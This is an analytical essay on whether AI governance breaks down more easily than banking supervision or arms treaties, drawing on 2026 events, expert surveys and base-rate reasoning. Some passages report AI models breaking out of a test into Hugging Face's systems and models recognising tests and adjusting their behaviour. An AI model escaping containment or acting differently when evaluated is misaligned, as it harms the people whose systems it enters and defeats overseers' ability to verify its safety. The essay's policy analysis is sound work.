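Anyone who misjudged how quickly AI would learn to hack was likely to misjudge the policies that followed. Analysts of missile treaties seldom had this problem, because missiles changed little from one year to the next. The pace of the technology is therefore one reason to think AI governance is unusually fragile, but some other considerations suggest the opposite. Outsiders can check an indicator for most of these considerations, though the data are often poor.

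### Reasons to expect more breakdowns

Rules contain assumptions about technology that can stop being true. When the EU exempted most testing from its AI Act in 2024, a test could hardly hurt anyone outside the laboratory. By July 2026, models had escaped from a laboratory. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) stress that the summer's incidents happened during development and testing, so rules about public releases would not have prevented them. They cite a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong. The EU's assumption lasted about two years, compared with about four for the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2004 assumption that lenders would always accept good collateral. AI rules may go out of date faster than banking rules, but two examples are too few to establish this.

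An outdated assumption usually makes governance drift gradually, and a breakdown also requires someone with power to react. An article in Lawfare argued that the US government should use the warning it got from Mythos to hire technical staff and standardize its tests. Otherwise, it said, the next such jump in capability might leave officials able only to crack down or accept the model. If that is right, unprepared officials are as dangerous as fast technology. Preparation is fairly easy to check. For example, the government still had not published its testing framework in mid-October 2026.

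Slow rule-making also doesn't prevent fast action. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei complained of "a slow and rickety policy apparatus" on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the government forced his company to withdraw two models in an afternoon.

A second factor is who could end an arrangement without anyone else's consent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rated six arrangements on criteria that included whether they would weaken gradually under stress or fail all at once. It rated the EU AI Act, the use of sentencing software in American courts and international nuclear inspections "adequate". The UK's AI Security Institute was "strained" because a ministerial decision created it, no statute protects it, and its mandate changed twice in 15 months. AI companies' voluntary commitments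 were "failing". Nothing outside a company takes over if its internal safety work collapses or its key staff leave.

The sixth rating, for the US regulator of medical devices, is surprising. The regulator has decades of experience and can order recalls, but Rost rated its resilience as only "strained", partly because it had lost about 15 percent of its workforce. A regulator without enough staff can make only limited use of its legal powers. These ratings are one analyst's judgments, and Rost warns that the sample is not enough to tell whether voluntary commitments are weak because they are voluntary or because the models they cover are so capable.

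One of Rost's premises, based on evidence that runs to early 2026, was that no institution could compel a leading AI company to modify, delay or withdraw a model. That stopped being true in June, when the Commerce Department did so. Rost was right that the voluntary system was fragile, but expected it to be eroded by competition between companies rather than to give way to a government order.

The fastest changes in AI governance since 2025 all came from the US executive branch: the end of Biden's order, the letter to Anthropic, the withdrawal of that letter and the limits on GPT-5.6. Hendrix calls such "ad hoc and wild swings" an argument for a proper regulatory system. These changes are good evidence that executive discretion makes an arrangement fragile, but little evidence that AI governance is more prone to sudden change than earlier systems, because US presidents also ended the dollar's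 link to gold and announced the withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

#### Few companies, separate plans

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and each writes its own safety policy. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that these policies set out when a company must strengthen its own safeguards but include little about how companies would act together if prevention failed. In a crisis, companies would therefore be having some of their most important discussions for the first time.

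The policies contain one link between companies. Anthropic has noted that it may lower a required safeguard if another developer passes the same capability threshold without that safeguard. Mengesha welcomes Anthropic's openness about this condition but points out that it relaxes a commitment. A forecaster can check whether any policy also has a clause that tightens safeguards when a rival has an accident.

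Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players contribute to a common fund to avoid a shared disaster. When players are unsure how much is needed or how bad the disaster would be, contributions collapse, even among those who want to cooperate. AI companies are similarly unsure which capabilities are dangerous. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies and agencies would file plans in advance for how they would respond to given events. The registry would also help forecasters, who now have to guess at those responses.

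Experts on AI risk take the competitive pressure seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them in three rounds in late 2025. Racing between developers or states tied for the most severe of 24 risks. The experts put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6 percent, or about 7 percent if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. But these are estimates of harm, which a race can cause whether or not any agreement breaks down.

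#### Changing positions and public opinion

Company positions on regulation can change within days. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* reports that in one week of September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and dropped its opposition to four Californian bills. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of the bills the next day, creating the first state framework for independent audits of AI. AI Central suspects OpenAI of the same commercial motive that The Decoder saw in the company's June proposals.

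A company that has changed its mind once can do so again, so a voluntary pledge that depends on its support is unreliable. The company's support matters less once a bill has become law. If OpenAI turned against the Californian laws next year, it would still have to obey them. Whether a shift in opinion has a lasting effect may therefore depend on whether a bill was ready to sign at the time.

The public has wanted more AI regulation than the Trump administration. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. In a December 2025 poll, support for more regulation exceeded opposition by 48 percentage points. Trump signed an order against state AI laws that month.

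Even a gap this large is weak evidence that official policy is about to give way. Voters told the pollsters openly what they wanted, so this is not preference falsification. The gap had also existed for at least a year before the June restrictions, which followed a complaint from a company and pressure from security officials. Both polls predate the incidents of 2026 and asked about regulation in general, which people may favour while disliking a particular rule.

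The most striking evidence of what AI company staff think is the July letter, which has more than 1,100 signatures. It gives a minimum for how many employees wanted a way to slow development, but doesn't show how many others agreed but kept quiet, or how many disagreed. Researchers could anonymously survey employees about what they think and what they believe their colleagues think, as researchers in Riyadh did with married men. Repeating the survey every few months would show whether a hidden majority was forming.

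### Reasons to expect fewer breakdowns

Statutes are hard to repeal. The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk AI but kept the AI Act, and American state laws have survived two attempts in Congress to override them. The Act also proved relevant to an event its drafters had not imagined, the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the break-in, though later incidents may fall outside it.

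A law that is hard to repeal can still be weakly enforced. Rost notes that by early 2025, only three of the EU's 27 member states had named both of the national authorities that the AI Act requires. When the deadline passed that August, 14 had named none. The number of working authorities is a better sign of durability than the number of votes needed for repeal, because the Act could remain in force for years with few people enforcing it.

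Money is another source of stability, at least for arrangements the industry likes. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, collect some figures:

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Estimated capital spending by the largest cloud companies, 2026 | $527 billion |
| EU budget for enforcing and implementing the AI Act | €1 billion |
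| UK government's initial funding for its AI safety institute, over two years | £100 million |
| Digital industry's lobbying in Brussels, 2025 | $175 million |

The lobbying figure rose by more than 50 percent in four years. In 2023 the industry had seven times as many meetings with the European Commission about AI as civil society groups did, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*.

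These sums are better evidence of which way the rules are being pushed than of how long they will last. Lobbying that helps preserve light rules also puts pressure on strict ones, and the EU postponed its strictest rules. Investment also failed to protect companies' freedom to release models in June 2026, when a complaint from one of Anthropic's largest investors led to the shutdown.

Fragmentation offers better protection against sudden change, because AI rules come from many governments and others may step in when one withdraws. After Trump revoked Biden's AI order, California passed a law that requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents. This filled only part of the gap, because a state that can demand reports cannot necessarily block a release.

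New laws could remove this protection. As first introduced in Congress, the FRONTIER Act would have let the federal government order an emergency shutdown and would have permanently overridden state laws on the same subject. A single under secretary of commerce would have been responsible for enforcing it. The blogger Zvi pointed out in *AI #179 Part 2* that if this official took no interest, nobody, including the states, could enforce the law. The sponsors have since revised the bill so that it would no longer override stronger state laws. The first version would have made the rules both stricter and easier to disable. Someone assessing a new AI law should therefore check how strict it is and how many people would have to neglect it before it stopped working.

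#### Slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but think society will change more slowly, because people and organisations take time to adapt. They argue that this will limit the pace of change more than AI's abilities do, and they call institutions an important source of stability in a turbulent period. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but patients will still wait years for clinical trials.

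This is plausible for hospitals and law firms, but it doesn't mean that rules about AI will be stable. Thousands of people at a drug company have to change what they do before AI transforms its work, whereas the Commerce secretary was able to act with a single letter. Slow institutions can also make sudden change more likely. If an agency takes five years to amend a rule and the technology outgrows it in two, the rule fits the technology less and less for three years, and officials may then replace it in a hurry. Jones and Baumgartner found a similar pattern in public budgets.

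Kapoor and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they also think institutions need serious reform. For example, they propose studying how to speed up drug testing instead of treating its present pace as fixed. A regulator that updates its guidance every year is less likely to need an emergency order than one that waits for a crisis, so the sign to check is how often a regulator makes small amendments.

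### Does major change have to wait for a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on much without a crisis. The United States and China each want an advantage over the other, companies hold most of the technical knowledge, and international bodies cannot enforce decisions. Rapid progress towards global rules may be possible only when doing nothing is too harmful. A crisis forces quick decisions and makes them harder for opponents to block. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, for example, led to binding safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked.

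They add that such an opening closes when attention moves elsewhere. What governments achieve before then depends on whether people see the event as a shared danger, whether someone has accepted authority to act, whether channels for cooperation already exist, and whether the main actors' interests align. They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, warns against relying on a shock. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, an essay that predates the incidents of 2026, gives three reasons:

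- The shock may never come. Near-misses seldom make headlines, and jobs may disappear too gradually for any single month to alarm the public.
- People may not recognize it. A cyberattack carried out with AI can look like the work of a skilled gang until investigators report much later.
- It may help the wrong cause. If the first shock is a deepfake scandal, politicians may regulate deepfakes and consider the matter settled.

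His analogy is the Maginot Line. France heeded the warning but prepared for the wrong attack, and in 1940 German forces went around the fortifications it had completed in 1938.

#### The test of 2026

An incident in July 2026 provided an early test of both arguments. OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. This fits one form of AI crisis that Wilkinson and colleagues had listed, a model failure that reveals a gap between assumed and actual human control. Whether it was serious enough to count as a crisis is open to dispute. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the rhetoric "very overblown" in Mother Jones' *OpenAI hacking fiasco exposes "deeply insufficient" system to protect the public* (2026). The models hacked while OpenAI was testing their ability to do so, with the safeguards switched off. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands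 Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) took nearly the opposite view, that the incident had shattered the premise that existing safety practices could contain such systems.

Governments made little progress on AI globally. *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic* (Bryant, 2026) reports that the UN Security Council met in September to discuss AI, and that Sam Altman told it that even a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe would be unacceptable. At the end of that month, *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) described governments as mostly debating, drafting and waiting. No large binding international agreement had followed by early December.

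This doesn't refute Wilkinson and colleagues, who wrote that a crisis could create an opening but that not every crisis does. However, their argument can't be tested if people decide afterwards that any event that didn't lead to a treaty was too small to count. Wilkinson and colleagues could fix this by naming in advance a level of damage, such as a hundred deaths or $10 billion in losses, and a deadline for the agreement that should follow.

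Their claim about existing institutions held up better. In June the government used a 2018 export control law because it had no law on dangerous AI models. After the July break-in, Herbosch found that the EU's reporting duty already applied. Bolt (2026) reported in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thought existing cyber laws were probably enough, although his own company had been the victim. Existing powers can thus shape the response to a crisis and weaken the case for new powers.

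Preparation also mattered. *Best practices already exist* argues that a crisis leads to policy only where people have prepared in advance. California had bills ready and enacted two of them within about two months of the break-in. Members of Congress were still drafting or revising their main proposals in December, and nothing passed. This one comparison cannot separate the effect of preparation from that of politics, since California's government was also more willing to regulate.

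Events in 2026 went against Leicht's first two warnings. The July break-in was close to a near-miss, yet it made headlines around the world and helped to produce new state laws, the White House accord and calls for a slowdown. AI was also identified as the cause without delay, because OpenAI announced it. AI's role may not be identified so quickly when a criminal gang uses it, so the warning about unrecognized attacks still applies in those cases.

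The third warning has more support. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026) argues that self-serving hype about the break-in was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. AI Central likewise complained that the proposed audits and reporting rules ignored the engineering mistakes that had let the models out. That complaint is partly unfair, because Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, where they could inspect the test environments. Leicht also feared that a shock would push aside the people who already worked on advanced AI, but the leading companies instead played a major part in writing the response.

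Leicht thinks the first shock matters most because politicians then take sides and are reluctant to move. There is little sign of this yet. The June dispute set the government against Anthropic, but by September the president and Anthropic were signing the same accord. In an interview before the midterms, ChinaTalk's *how ai becomes a political crisis*, Leicht expected a different kind of shock, caused by job losses. A few local cases might be enough to set it off, such as 20,000 people losing their jobs at companies that blame AI, because so many voters have children who hope for white-collar careers. The prediction has no date, which makes it harder to score.

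### AI beside banks and missiles

Voluntary bank supervision and arms control are useful comparisons because, like AI governance, they depended on a few powerful actors. The table compares three arrangements from these fields with three from AI governance, as of December 2026.

| Arrangement | Age | Legal force | Actors | Cost of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC supervision of investment banks | 4 years when it ended | Voluntary | Five banks and a regulator | Finding another supervisor to satisfy EU rules |
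| INF Treaty | 31 years when it ended | Binding, but no judge | Two main governments | Six months' notice |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 56 years | Binding | Nearly all states | Three months' notice; possible sanctions |
| White House accord | 2 months | None | Six companies and the president | Some damage to reputation |
| Companies' safety policies | About 3 years at most | None, unless a law or contract applies | One company each | Some damage to reputation |
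| EU AI Act | 2 years | Statute | EU institutions and 27 member states | For a company, giving up the EU market |

The White House accord is most like the SEC's programme. Both are voluntary schemes for a few large firms, though the accord is even easier to leave. Before the crisis, the SEC's programme suffered from timid supervision rather than from firms leaving, which is a reason to watch the accord's auditors at least as closely as departures. If every company passes every audit for two years, that could mean that all is well or that the auditors are timid.

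The length of notice required for withdrawal seems to matter little. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections survived North Korea's withdrawal, even though the treaty requires only half as much notice as the INF Treaty did.

AI agreements are also harder to verify than nuclear ones, an important difference that the table omits. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium. Rost points out that AI testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models also recognize tests with up to 80 percent accuracy and adjust their behaviour. A company could therefore break an AI agreement without anyone noticing, or be accused of breaking one it had kept. This probably makes breakdowns both more likely and harder to detect, so counting visible failures could make AI governance look more stable than it is.

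#### The problem of age

The most obvious difference in the table is age, and it distorts the comparison. Laplace's rule, which uses only how long an arrangement has lasted, gives the EU AI Act a 25 percent chance of ending in the next year and the Non-Proliferation Treaty a 1.7 percent chance. It would give any two-year-old law the same 25 percent, whatever its subject.

For something as new as the accord, the rule's estimate depends mostly on the unit of time chosen. The accord has not yet survived a whole year, so counting in years gives it a 50 percent chance of ending within a year. It has survived two months, and counting in months raises that chance to 80 percent.

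The older arrangements in these comparisons have also survived their early years. People who compare AI with arms control are more likely to think of the Non-Proliferation Treaty than of a pact that failed after eighteen months and was forgotten. Geddes's lesson about revolutions, that choosing cases by their outcome can bias the conclusion, applies here too. A fair test would compare AI rules with banking rules and treaties at the same age, including those historians have neglected.

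### Fragile parts and a fragile whole

AI governance can have many fragile parts without being fragile as a whole. Suppose there are twenty arrangements, each with an independent 10 percent chance of breaking down in a year. At least one will break down in 88 percent of years. More than half will break down in the same year only about once in 1.4 million years. If there is also a 2 percent chance each year of a shock that brings down most of them together, such a widespread breakdown will happen about once in fifty years, and nearly all the risk of it will come from what the arrangements have in common.

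Several AI governance arrangements depend on one American administration, including the White House accord, the unpublished testing framework and the controls on chip exports. The international network of AI safety institutes weakened when the United States withdrew from joint testing. Britain's institute cannot compel companies to give it access to their models, so it relies on their cooperation. The EU AI Act and the state laws depend less on the White House, although it has put pressure on both. Even without a base rate, an analyst could now list every arrangement, identify whose cooperation each one needs, and count how many would fail if any one party withdrew.

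Shared dependence can also make many parts of a system change together without failing. The July break-in pushed California, the White House and several companies towards stricter control within about ten weeks. None of the older rules had to collapse, since the accord and the Californian laws added to them.

Determining whether AI governance breaks down more often than earlier systems would take far more data. Suppose 10 percent of new AI arrangements break down each year, compared with 5 percent of equally new arrangements in other fields. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting even this large a difference, a researcher would need about 430 combined years of observation for each group, for example by following 60 arrangements for a little over seven years. Historians could start assembling the comparison group of bank schemes and treaties from archives now, but the data on the AI group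 would not be complete until about 2034.
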